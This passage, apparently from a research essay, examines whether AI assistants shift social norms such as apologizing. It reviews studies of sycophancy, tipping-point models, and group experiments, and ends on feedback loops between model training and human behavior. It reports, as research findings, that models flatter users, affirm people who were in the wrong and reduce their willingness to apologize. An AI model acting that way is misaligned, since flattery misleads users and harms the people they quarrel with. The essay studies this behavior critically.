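The assistant told Anna and Ben that they each bore 20 percent of the blame for their quarrel, 30 points less than the impartial colleague would have said. A researcher who compared only the two verdicts on Anna might miss this error and conclude that the advice was varied and had no lean, because her share was 20 percent when she asked and 80 percent when Ben asked, which average to the colleague's 50 percent. Adding more users would not make the errors cancel, because they all favor the person asking. Anna and Ben each decide whether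 to apologize by looking at their own share, and since together they accept only 40 percent of the blame, each may go on waiting for the other to apologize.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models affirmed what users had done or planned to do, as a share of all replies that took a clear position. They used 11,587 prompts: 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 descriptions of problematic actions such as lying or forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from the forum r/AmITheAsshole, where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all 2,000 cases, the community had voted that the poster was in the wrong.

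The models affirmed users 49 percent more often than people did. This headline figure is an average across the general requests and the Reddit posts (Stanford, 2026), and it appears to be a difference in percentage points. People affirmed the user in 39 percent of the general requests, and The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that the rates for the 11 models were 38 to 55 points higher. The average model therefore affirmed the user in about 87 percent of those requests.

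The models sided with the user on 51 percent of the Reddit posts and 47 percent of the problematic actions. The Reddit figure is hard to interpret alone because Cheng and colleagues tested only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and a model that decided each case by coin toss would also side with half of these posters. The general requests give clearer evidence that models favor the user, since every model sided with the user far more often than humans did.

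All 11 models tended to take the user's side in general requests for everyday advice, but they differed much more on the Reddit posts, where the community had condemned the poster. According to The Decoder, Gemini affirmed 18 percent of these posters, and a Qwen model affirmed 79 percent.

### What affirmation does to an apology

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit conflicts in which the community had blamed the poster. They read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict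 of their own with a model for eight rounds.

They all then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their behavior. The table shows the average difference in ratings between people who received endorsement and people who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Belief in having been right | Willingness to repair |
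|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, supposed author varied (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The messages to the other person showed the same effect. In an exploratory analysis, 75 percent of participants who received disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who received endorsing replies. The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which might explain part of the effect.

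These judgments did not change significantly when the reply had a mechanical tone or when participants knew an AI had written it. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Those who considered their adviser more objective were affected more strongly, which is unfortunate because participants often called the endorsing models "objective" or "fair".

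The experiments had no neutral group, so they can't show whether endorsement made people less willing to apologize or disapproval made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took supposedly neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral group difficult to create. This matters for norms because, if the difference came mostly from disapproval, ordinary assistants may leave people about as willing to apologize as they would have been without advice.

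It is also unclear how much repair would have been desirable in the third experiment. Some participants were presumably in the right, but the disapproving model still criticized them, so a few of the apologies it encouraged may not have been owed. In the imagined conflicts, by contrast, a community had judged that the person was at fault.

The experiments provide evidence for the third premise that the survey of models does not. They show that a tendency common to many models moves people in the same direction on a question of conduct, even though each person gets advice about a different quarrel. The researchers measured intentions immediately after the advice, so they did not learn whether anyone actually apologized. They also did not ask whether participants thought other people still expected an apology.

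### Would a friend have said the same?

In July 2026, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter about these results by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal effect but questions the comparison with people, because the judgments of strangers on Reddit may not reflect how people respond to someone they know. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng's remark that "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically."

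Meng's objection matters because whether advice counts as homogenized depends on what users would otherwise have heard. If Anna would have complained to a friend who always takes her side, the assistant has replaced one source of flattery with another. Participants reacted the same way whether they thought the reply came from a person or an AI, so a flattering friend would presumably do as much harm as a flattering assistant, which leaves the question of how often friends flatter.

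Cheng and colleagues reply, in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, that the right comparison depends on the role an assistant plays, and that users give it several roles at once. They compared assistants with people who had no stake in the conflict because many users regard an assistant as a neutral outsider. The result also held when they used judgments from paid online workers instead of Reddit. They concede that nobody knows whether a comparison with close friends would make the difference larger or smaller.

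There are reasons to expect friends to give different advice from strangers. As Cheng and colleagues mention, friends are accountable for their advice in a way that strangers are not. A friend who works in the same office has to face Ben the next morning and may have already heard his version. She also remembers that Anna said the same thing about her last three colleagues. But a friend has more to lose than a stranger by telling Anna she was wrong. Researchers could settle this by having people describe the same quarrel to a friend and to an assistant, then comparing how often each takes their side.

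Meng also warns that less sycophantic assistants might seem less empathetic and useful, and that fewer people might want them as a result. The experiment on tone suggests that developers need not choose between kindness and candor, since a warm disapproving reply had much the same effect on people's judgments as a cold one. But building an assistant that is both kind and candid may be harder than writing a single reply. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* found that training for warmth can change the content of a model's answers as well as their tone. It tested this by adding a user's mistaken belief to a factual question and checking whether the model's answer moved toward it.

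### Can personalization and competition restore variety?

An assistant that knows its user could give advice that suits her rather than the average person, and advice from such assistants might vary as much as their users do. This personalization would weaken the third premise considerably if it adapted to facts about people's situations, such as whether a woman has somewhere to go if she leaves her husband.

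Adapting to people's opinions is different. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* reports an argument by Sorensen and colleagues that models trained on human feedback tend to be "steerable", and that this can favor agreeable answers over accurate or diverse ones. If an assistant learns that Ben thinks apologies are for the weak and advises him accordingly, the town's advice becomes more varied, but only because each resident hears his own opinion repeated back to him. Ben would have met more disagreement by asking two colleagues at random.

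Users can also ask an assistant to answer in the style of a particular community. Van Nuenen tested this on 500 posts by telling the models to respond as a commenter on the forum would. The gap between models and people shrank by 48 percent for hedging and by 38 percent for recommendations to leave. But the models already offered more validation relative to explicit permission to act than people did, and that gap widened by 77 percent. DeepSeek's replies came to resemble the forum's, while GPT-4.1-nano continued to hedge. So instructions can recover some of the variety, but how much depends on the AI model. Users also have to know what they are missing, and in the model by Castro and colleagues, people whose preferences are close to the default don't bother to ask.

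Competition between companies would help if their models leaned independently. Suppose five companies have equal market shares and each model's lean has a standard deviation of 10 points. By the formula above, the standard deviation of the average lean across users would be 4.5 points if the leans were independent, but 8.2 if they had a correlation of 0.6. Unequal shares also limit the benefit. If the leans were independent but one company had 80 percent of users and the others 5 percent each, the standard deviation would be 8.1 points, compared with 10 for a single model.

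The evidence suggests that models from different companies resemble each other a good deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the third of the time expected from guessing. This figure excludes questions that both models answered correctly, where good models should agree anyway. It is a rate of agreement, not a correlation, so it can't go into the formula as ρ = 0.6. Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models from different companies, so models may become more alike as companies improve them.

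They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to advice because it calls for judgment. They measured how far each model's ratings differed from human ones, and these differences had a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair of models from different companies. Part of that correlation must come from the human ratings, since an eccentric human rating makes every model look wrong in the same way. In a simulated job market, each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if the firms had chosen interviewees at random. Human recruiters would also agree about the weakest applicants, so the models' similarity explains only some of the difference. Still, someone who consults several assistants may often get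 the same opinion from them.

Competition could make the most difference to sycophancy, because the models varied widely in how often they sided with posters whom the community had condemned, from 18 to 79 percent of the time. A user who wanted a candid adviser could find one. But participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated replies that sided with them 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were about 13 percent more willing to return to the model for similar questions. If people choose an assistant by how much they like its answers, Anna and Ben may try several and each settle on one that blames the other person.

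## From changed individuals to a changed norm

Suppose the first three premises hold, and a year of similar advice has made most people in a town slightly less willing to apologize after a quarrel. The fourth premise is that people's expectations of one another then change too. According to models of collective behavior, a slight change in individuals may have no effect on the norm or end it altogether, rather than weakening it slightly.

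### A hundred people in a square

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must join before he does. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins him because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting first.

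The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what individuals are like from what a group does. So if apologies disappear from one office but survive in another, assistants may not have changed people more in the first office.

The idea also applies to norms, because a threshold puts a number on the word "enough" in Bicchieri's definition. A conditional follower apologizes as long as enough others do, and her threshold is the share of people who must stop before she stops too. Let r(t) be the share who have stopped by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

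r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

and the process comes to rest where F(r) = r. The table applies this rule to a large town whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

| Average threshold | Share of people who end up not apologizing |
|---|---|
| 40% | Less than 0.1% |
| 35% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 24% | Practically everyone |

If assistants lowered the average threshold from 40 to 35 percent, hardly anyone would notice, but lowering it from 25 to 24 percent would end the norm, even though the effect on individuals is only a fifth as large. So the small effects found in spillover experiments could matter a great deal or not at all, depending on how close a norm is to collapse.

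Real people don't apply their thresholds so exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced the strict rule with a probability of joining,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where T is a person's threshold, L is the percentage who have already joined, and a smaller m means more randomness. With m at 0.2, one of the values they used, each of the two people with threshold 2 in Granovetter's second crowd has a 45 percent chance of joining a lone rioter. The chance that at least one of them does is about 70 percent, so the gap at threshold 1 no longer reliably stops the riot. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness makes outcomes depend less on the accidents of who is in a crowd and more on how strongly its members favor the change, particularly in large groups. In a country where millions use the same assistants, a shared lean might therefore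 matter more than Granovetter's example suggests.

Both models assume that people can see how many others have joined, but a missing apology is harder to notice than a broken window.

### How large a minority has to be

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether real groups tip. They assigned 194 people to ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs and both typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own choices and their partners', but every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates who always used the same alternative name.

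In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, an average of 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25 percent or more, most of the others adopted it. The share was between 72 and 100 percent in groups with 25 to 27 percent confederates, and 100 percent in the group with 31 percent. In one pair of groups, a single additional confederate made the difference between failure and success.

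The result fits a simple model in which people remember about a dozen past encounters and choose the name most likely to earn a reward. But Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 percent figure is not universal. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) cites other theoretical estimates of 10 to 40 percent, and some observational studies suggesting that as little as 0.3 percent can be enough to change a convention. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments by Andreoni and colleagues in which measurable features of a population predicted its tipping point.

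People may be more attached to a norm such as apologizing than to an arbitrary name for a face. Centola and colleagues calculated that a bias toward the established name would raise the critical mass only slightly. But their participants had known that name for only minutes, and the calculation doesn't show how people would defend a custom they grew up with.

Some users of assistants could act like the confederates without meaning to. A man who always sends his assistant's drafts unchanged will keep apologizing, or keep leaving apologies out, however his colleagues behave, because the assistant's default doesn't adjust to them. If a quarter of an office did this, the others might come to expect the default behavior.

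The closest test is *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which put language-model agents into groups of people. In each of 40 rounds, participants met in random pairs, described the same abstract shape, and then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers measured consensus by the average similarity of the final descriptions.

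| Share of agents in the group | Consensus at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

With a few agents in the group, people converged on a human description, and the agents seemed to help. With more agents, people and agents interfered with each other. When agents made up 75 percent of the group, it agreed again, but on the agents' kind of description. The group with few agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with many used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The agents had an advantage because their initial descriptions of the shape were similar and they changed them less than people did. Chen and colleagues also report that people at first resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, then adopted it as it became common.

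In a group where one-third of the members were agents, the researchers instructed the agents to stick to their own expressions. The agents then had more influence on the ideas in the final descriptions, but consensus fell by another 10 percent. Consensus rose back to 0.73 when the agents used a smaller model, so the pattern depends on the model. The condition with 12.5 percent agents had only three agents, which implies about 24 participants and apparently a single group. One group of people may settle on a rabbit and the next on something else by chance, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the percentages.

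Ashery and colleagues found that groups of language-model agents also form and overturn conventions without people. However, the researchers do not treat the agents as stand-ins for humans, and these groups contain no human expectations that could change.

### How a phrase gets into the marking criteria

*Technohybridism*, by Liapis and Panagopoulos, describes a different route from individual behavior to a norm, through institutions. The essay gives three signs that wording from a machine has become a norm. People correct departures from it, they expect it of each other, and institutions write it into templates, style guides or marking criteria. The wording can become a norm even if nobody knows that a machine first produced it.

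Liapis and Panagopoulos illustrate this with the school mentioned earlier, where a model's phrasings end up in the grading rubric, though they do not claim that it has happened anywhere. Suppose a model often proposes that a good essay "acknowledges multiple perspectives", and a teacher who is behind with her grading accepts the phrase in her comments on thirty essays. The phrase is now common, but a student who ignores it loses no marks. The teacher's colleagues copy her comments for their own classes, and students begin to notice the repetition. Once the department puts the phrase in the rubric, a student who argues forcefully for one side loses a mark, and new teachers assume the school has always wanted this.

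Only two of the three signs match the definitions of a norm discussed earlier. Correction is a sanction in the sense used by Leibo and colleagues, and mutual expectation is what Bicchieri requires. Codification matches neither definition, since a school could have a rubric that everyone ignores. But it makes correction and mutual expectation much more likely, because a rubric is public. Like the newspaper in the imagined town, it lets each person know what everyone else has been told. A department of twelve teachers can therefore create an expectation that thousands of private conversations might not. Liapis and Panagopoulos accordingly argue that institutions whose choices persist, such as schools, journals and courts, have more power over the outcome than individual users do.

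Norms can change this way only if some institution writes them down. A company might include guidance on apologies in its instructions for answering customers or in its staff code of conduct, but no one writes such guidance for quarrels between sisters.

The essay also argues that small influences can accumulate. If a modest share of what circulates comes from a stable machine repertoire and stays in use, the language gradually moves toward that repertoire. Suppose machine phrases permanently replace 2 percent of a school's remaining original stock phrases each month. After five years, about 70 percent would have been replaced (1 − 0.98⁶⁰), though no single month's change looked unusual.

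This seems to conflict with the threshold models, in which small influences can disappear, but the outcome depends on whether anything pulls people back to their old behavior. In Centola's groups with smaller minorities, participants who adopted the new name eventually returned to the old one because most of their partners still used it. There is no such pressure against a phrase in a rubric. Norms of apology are probably more like Centola's names than the school's phrases, since a person who skips an apology soon meets someone who expected one.

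### What assistants have already changed

Liapis and Panagopoulos arrange the possible evidence in steps, each of which would matter more than the one before but is harder to demonstrate. The signs of a norm span all the steps and appear here in the last row.

| What would change | Evidence they find so far |
|---|---|
| How often people use particular words | Substantial for academic, institutional and spoken English |
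| Stock phrases, templates and the usual order of a text | Emerging |
| Perspectives and kinds of argument | Experiments lasting a single session |
| Definitions, distinctions and the inferences people accept | None |
| Correction, expectation and codification | No systematic evidence |

At the bottom of the ladder, researchers have estimated how much text involves AI. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite Kobak and colleagues, who found that at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts in 2024 were processed with language models. They also cite Liang and colleagues, who estimated that by late 2024 language models had helped write about 14 percent of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24 percent in corporate ones. In peer reviews for AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, the figure was between 6.5 and 16.9 percent, and it was higher when reviewers were close to the deadline. These estimates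 are two years old, and they cover only the text, so they don't show whether a scientist who pastes in a paragraph from an assistant also talks differently.

Speech is better evidence that people have changed. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched 737,083 hours of podcasts for words that ChatGPT favored, such as "delve". A classifier had screened the podcasts for unscripted talk. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers used a "synthetic control", a weighted combination of other words whose frequency followed that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The estimated effect is any gap between the two after the release.

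In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was about 44 percent above this baseline 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The increase was about 30 percent in education and business podcasts and 9 percent in a general sample, and there was no increase in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most strongly, 28 became more common relative to their baselines, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount. The researchers found no such increase when they repeated the analysis using earlier dates for the release.

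They also ran an experiment with 496 people to see whether talking to a chatbot could cause this. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud for a future human player. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other synonym 23 percent of the time. Participants picked up the word just by playing the game, since the chatbot didn't recommend it.

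The later decline of "delve" may be better evidence about norms than its rise. By the last months in the data, its use was 15 percent below the baseline in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below in the general sample. Yakura and colleagues note that the decline began around the time OpenAI released a newer model free of charge and people began to recognize "delve" as a sign of AI writing. If the newer model used the word less, that could explain a return to the baseline, but a drop below it suggests that some speakers were avoiding the word. They may have worried that listeners would think they sounded like a chatbot. That would be a normative expectation, and assistants would have helped create it by making people want to sound different from them. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed above their baselines.

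For the second step of the ladder, Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward Western styles. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, an account of an opinion article, quotes the psychologist Yalda Daryani saying that AI is now "deciding what sounds polite". If so, the effects on style would also affect manners. Agarwal's experiment shows that AI-assisted writing converges, but a norm would change only if readers in India came to expect the Western style and to find the older one rude or odd.

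Greater use of "delve" is also a change in vocabulary rather than a norm, because no one disapproves of a speaker who says "explore" instead. The podcast study does show that habits from an assistant can spread into a population's speech within about a year and reverse within another year.

### Groups that talk with AI help

Expectations form when people deal with each other, so experiments on whole groups come closer to testing the fourth premise. In *From Social Division to Cohesion with AI Message Suggestions*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) had 557 people discuss a divisive political topic online in small groups. After each three-minute round, participants could stay, join another group or start a new one. Some wrote unaided, some received suggestions from GPT-4o that helped them express their own opinion, and some received suggestions that also took account of the rest of the group's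 views and aimed at mutual understanding.

With the third kind of help, people who disagreed became more likely to end up in the same group. A measure of how closely the groups sorted people by opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell by 0.135 over four rounds. Suggestions that supported only the user's own opinion had no clear effect on this measure, but they widened the difference in opinion between groups.

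Only about 6 percent of participants changed their stance during a session, so the groups became more mixed almost entirely without persuasion. The messages had become warmer. Participants took 37 percent of them from the suggestions, nearly always without editing, and even the messages they wrote themselves were more positive than those of people without assistance. Those who used the suggestions most also sent the most messages, which gave the assistant's tone extra weight in the conversation. This could be read as a small norm of courtesy forming within a group, but Huq and colleagues did not ask participants what they expected of each other, and the discussion lasted only about 12 minutes.

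*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from a study of 680 people in groups of five. Apart from a control group, each group had one of four AI tools: a chat assistant, suggested replies, feedback on drafts or ideas for starting a conversation. All four tools led people to write longer comments, but also increased the number of dislikes. Participants with the chat assistant or the conversation starters found other people's comments less informative and lower in quality than the control group did. The researchers report that once AI had entered a thread, the conversation deteriorated even among people who were not using the tool.

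The two experiments don't contradict each other, because their tasks and measures differed. In Huq's experiment, the suggestions that helped were designed to take other people into account, whereas many of Møller's participants complained that the AI's wording was generic.

Møller and colleagues also measured something close to an empirical expectation by asking participants which of the others they believed were using AI tools. Participants in the control group, where nobody had been offered tools, picked about 14 percent of the others. Those in the groups with tools picked between 38 and 44 percent. So people do revise their beliefs about what others are doing after half an hour of reading one another's comments. These beliefs were about AI use itself, and it remains open whether people would revise their beliefs about courtesy or apologies as readily.

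### Telling the assistants' effect from everything else

A norm might have changed without assistants, as in the town where an older generation was dying out. The podcast study could account for this because it had years of recordings from before 2022, and for about 18 months most users talked to a single model with an unusual vocabulary. There is no similar record of expectations, so researchers who want to know what people in an office expected of each other in 2021 can only ask them to remember.

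If earlier measurements exist, researchers can compare how ratings changed in different firms. Suppose the appropriateness rating of apologizing falls from 0.8 to 0.6 in firms that adopt an assistant, and from 0.7 to 0.6 in firms that forbid one. The estimated effect of the assistant is then the extra fall of 0.1 in the first group. This method, called difference-in-differences, is sound only if the two kinds of firm would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Firms that ban assistants may be more traditional in other ways too, so researchers should check that the two groups' ratings moved in parallel for several years beforehand.

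A change could also spread from one group to the other, as it could in a town where only half the residents have assistants, so the comparison would probably understate the effect. If norms have tipping points, it would understate the effect further, because a study could find no change for three years and end just before people stopped apologizing.

Liapis and Panagopoulos list results that would count against AI as the cause of a change, such as the change beginning before people adopted AI or being equally large where few people used it. They add that assistants sometimes supply wording people would have chosen anyway. A comparison will then correctly show no change in the wording, even though it now depends on the assistant. Researchers could discover this dependence only by tracing where the wording came from.

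### How to catch a moral norm changing

An experiment could avoid many of these problems. Suppose a large employer with 120 offices plans to introduce an assistant, and agrees with its staff to assign access at random. Forty offices receive a version that recommends an apology whenever a user describes wronging a colleague. Another forty receive the same assistant, except that by default it does not suggest apologies. The last forty wait two years for an assistant. In the 80 offices that receive one immediately, a random third of the staff also go without it for those two years.

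Before the start and every six months afterwards, researchers would ask everyone whether a person who has wronged a colleague ought to apologize, how many of their colleagues had recently done so, and how appropriate their colleagues think it is not to apologize. They would pay for accurate answers to the second question and, as Krupka and Weber did, for ratings on the third that match other participants' ratings. They would also ask people who had been wronged whether they received an apology, since those who wronged them may remember it differently. Finally, they would check whether people enforce the norm, for instance by asking whether anyone had criticized a colleague for failing to apologize.

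The main comparison would be between staff without the assistant in the two kinds of office, since any difference between them must have come through other people. The researchers could then tell a random selection of staff how common apologies really were in their office and see whether those staff changed their behavior. If they did, that would indicate the conditional preference that separates a norm from a habit.

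The results for individual offices would matter as much as the average. The average would fall by a tenth if apologies vanished from four of the forty offices and stayed the same in the rest, or if they fell by a tenth in every office. The first pattern would suggest a tipping point and the second a gradual drift.

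## The loop in which models learn norms they have altered

Suppose apologies did become rarer in an office whose assistant played them down. The staff's messages would then contain fewer apologies, and people would complain less when the assistant left one out. A developer that trained its next model on those messages and reactions would teach it the new norm. The fifth premise is that such training teaches models the norms that assistants have changed, which affects what the models recommend next.

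If models don't learn from the norms they have altered, an assistant with a slight lean may move a norm only as far as its own position. If they do, the small shifts that assistants cause might add up to a change nobody chose, called norm drift.

### Four ways back to the model

An altered norm can reach a model through four channels, which differ greatly in speed.

| Channel | What carries the altered norm | How soon it can take effect | Whom it affects |
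|---|---|---|---|
| New training text | What people write after the norm has changed | Slowest, since it takes new writing and a newly trained model | Everyone who uses the new model |
| User ratings | Which replies people approve of | Weeks or months, with the next update | Everyone who uses the updated model |
| Memory | Notes on one user's earlier conversations | The next conversation | That user |
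| Written instructions | What a developer or business now considers appropriate | Hours, once somebody has rewritten them | Everyone the instructions cover |

Changed norms reach models slowly through new text, partly because people have to write it first. Someone who stops apologizing doesn't usually announce it, so a model has to pick up the change from messages in which an apology is missing. Old text also stays in the training material, so a model would learn from a few years of brisk emails alongside a century of advice columns. Leibo and colleagues call all methods that alter the model's network, including learning from human ratings, "expensive and slow".

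Ratings still affect models faster than new text does, because a developer can adjust an existing model without building another. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. In such an update, training scores the model's replies on several measures, which can include how often users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

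Users' ratings can pass a changed norm back to models because people judge replies by what they are used to. *Technohybridism* uses the term "normative feedback" for the process in which familiar behavior comes to seem appropriate and so changes the standard people apply next time. A user who has heard from an assistant for a year that adults needn't apologize may give a thumbs-down to a reply that tells her to apologize.

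Leibo and colleagues would like assistants to learn continually from approval and disapproval, including indirect signs such as a user's tone or an abandoned conversation, because norms change, sometimes quickly. But an assistant that learns continually would also learn sooner from norms it had itself altered. The researchers note that a developer could let a system learn a new norm at once but prevent it from acting on the norm until after testing. The delay is meant to avoid cases like Tay, a chatbot that a coordinated group of users taught to speak offensively. Tay also shows that feedback may come from a few determined people and not reflect a norm.

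Memory acts fastest, but on one person at a time. If a user adopts an opinion from her assistant, the assistant may later record it as her own, and that record may affect its next advice to her. Leibo and colleagues cite work by Glickman and Sharot suggesting that a bias can grow as a chatbot and its user reinforce each other. But a social norm would change only if this happened to many users in the same direction.

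A developer can change written instructions within hours, for example by editing the system prompt, the text a model receives before every user's message. But somebody first has to notice that a norm has changed and decide to follow it. Leibo and colleagues expect explicit rules to work best for broad prohibitions, such as "don't insult users", and less well for details that depend on context. Written instructions could therefore convey a rule such as "do not apologize for delays under ten minutes" more easily than a gradual change in how sorry people sound.

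### Model collapse, looping effects and echo chambers

The loop resembles better-known ones such as model collapse, a deterioration that can occur when developers train models on the output of other models. *Technohybridism* cites Shumailov and colleagues, who found that indiscriminate training of this kind makes the rarer parts of the original material disappear. Model collapse damages the model, and it could happen even if no one ever read the generated text. The loop in the fifth premise works through assistants changing people's idea of what to write, so it could run even on messages that people typed themselves.

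This difference affects the remedy. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a model that learns in every round from a mixture of fresh human text and its predecessor's output. If λ is the share of generated text, P\* the pattern in the human text and Pₜ the model's pattern after *t* rounds, then

Pₜ − P\* = λᵗ(P₀ − P\*).

Even when nine-tenths of the text is generated, the model's distance from the human pattern shrinks by a tenth each round, and less than a tenth of it remains after 22 rounds. This result assumes unlimited data and perfect training, and it is weaker if developers keep all the old generated text. When each round adds equal amounts of human and generated text to a growing pool, the distance shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of rounds. But a modest supply of fresh human text still stabilizes the model.

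Human-written text would not stabilize a norm in the same way. In Hardt's formula, P\* stays fixed, but people whose norms have changed write text that reflects the change. A filter that removed every machine-written sentence would still let their messages through, because people wrote them. To counter the drift, a developer would need text that assistants had not influenced, such as writing from before they existed, but this text would also lack later changes in norms that had nothing to do with assistants.

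The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effects" for what happens when people learn how others have classified them. A person with a diagnosis may see herself and behave differently because of it, and experts may then have to revise the diagnosis. *Technohybridism* distinguishes this from the influence of language models, which supply new wording rather than sorting people into kinds. An assistant could start Hacking's kind of loop by telling a user that she is "conflict-avoidant". It could also change a norm without labeling anyone, for instance by leaving apologies out of drafts.

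In an echo chamber, people hear only from those who agree with them. This separates groups from each other and can keep their views exactly as they are. The loop in the fifth premise changes views by feeding them back in slightly altered form, and it could run even in a town where everyone talks to everyone. The two could combine if each user's assistant remembered and repeated that user's opinions.

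### Predictions that change what they predict

Researchers in one branch of machine learning have worked out the mathematics of such loops. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Their example is a bank that predicts a customer is likely to default and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself false, as when drivers crowd onto a road because an app has described it as clear. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the process as a two-step cycle in which developers fit a model to data and use of the model then changes the data.

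A developer who trains an assistant to match what people say and approve of is in the same position as the bank, even though assistants don't usually publish forecasts, because the assistant's answers affect what people later say and approve of. Hardt includes chatbots and AI assistants in his list of examples.

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that arise once people use a model with settings θ, and ℓ for its loss, a measure of its errors. They define two kinds of success. A model θₛ is stable if no other model would do better on the data that θₛ itself brings about:

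θₛ minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θₛ).

A model θₒ is optimal if it has the smallest loss when each model is judged on the data that it would itself bring about:

θₒ minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ).

The paper's example is a biased coin, which we can recast as a forecast of apologies. Suppose that without a forecast, people apologize after 60 percent of quarrels at work and 40 percent of quarrels at home, and that a published forecast pulls their conduct toward it. For every 10 points by which the forecast for work exceeds 50 percent, people apologize 3 points more often there. For every 10 points by which the forecast for home falls below 50 percent, they apologize 3 points less often there. The formulas then give these figures.

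| Forecast | Predicted rate at work | Actual rate at work | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

A forecaster who starts at 60 percent, observes 63, publishes 63 and continues in this way ends up at 64.3. From then on the forecast comes exactly true and the data give no reason to revise it, even though it has moved people's conduct by 4.3 points. The optimal forecast is further from the truth but has a smaller average error, because its exaggeration makes people more predictable. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call reducing error in this way steering, and distinguish it from learning, in which a model improves by fitting people as they are.

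"Optimal" here refers only to accuracy, so neither definition can be used to judge whether it is good that people now apologize more at work and less at home. Accuracy is also sometimes the wrong aim. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness to prevent it, where successful prevention makes the prediction false.

A stable model may be inaccurate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges on the model with the largest loss. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasts can match outcomes on average in any chosen group and still explain none of the variation between people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a developer sees there gives no reason to change the model.

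Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. If any of their assumptions fails, it may never converge.

### The loop in numbers

The following example is an illustration, and none of its numbers comes from a measurement. Imagine a 100-point scale from "never apologize" to "always apologize". Let *h* be the norm that people would have without AI, *m* the norm that the model's answers express, and *n* the norm that people actually have. If *a* is the weight of the model's influence, then

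n = (1 − a)h + a·m.

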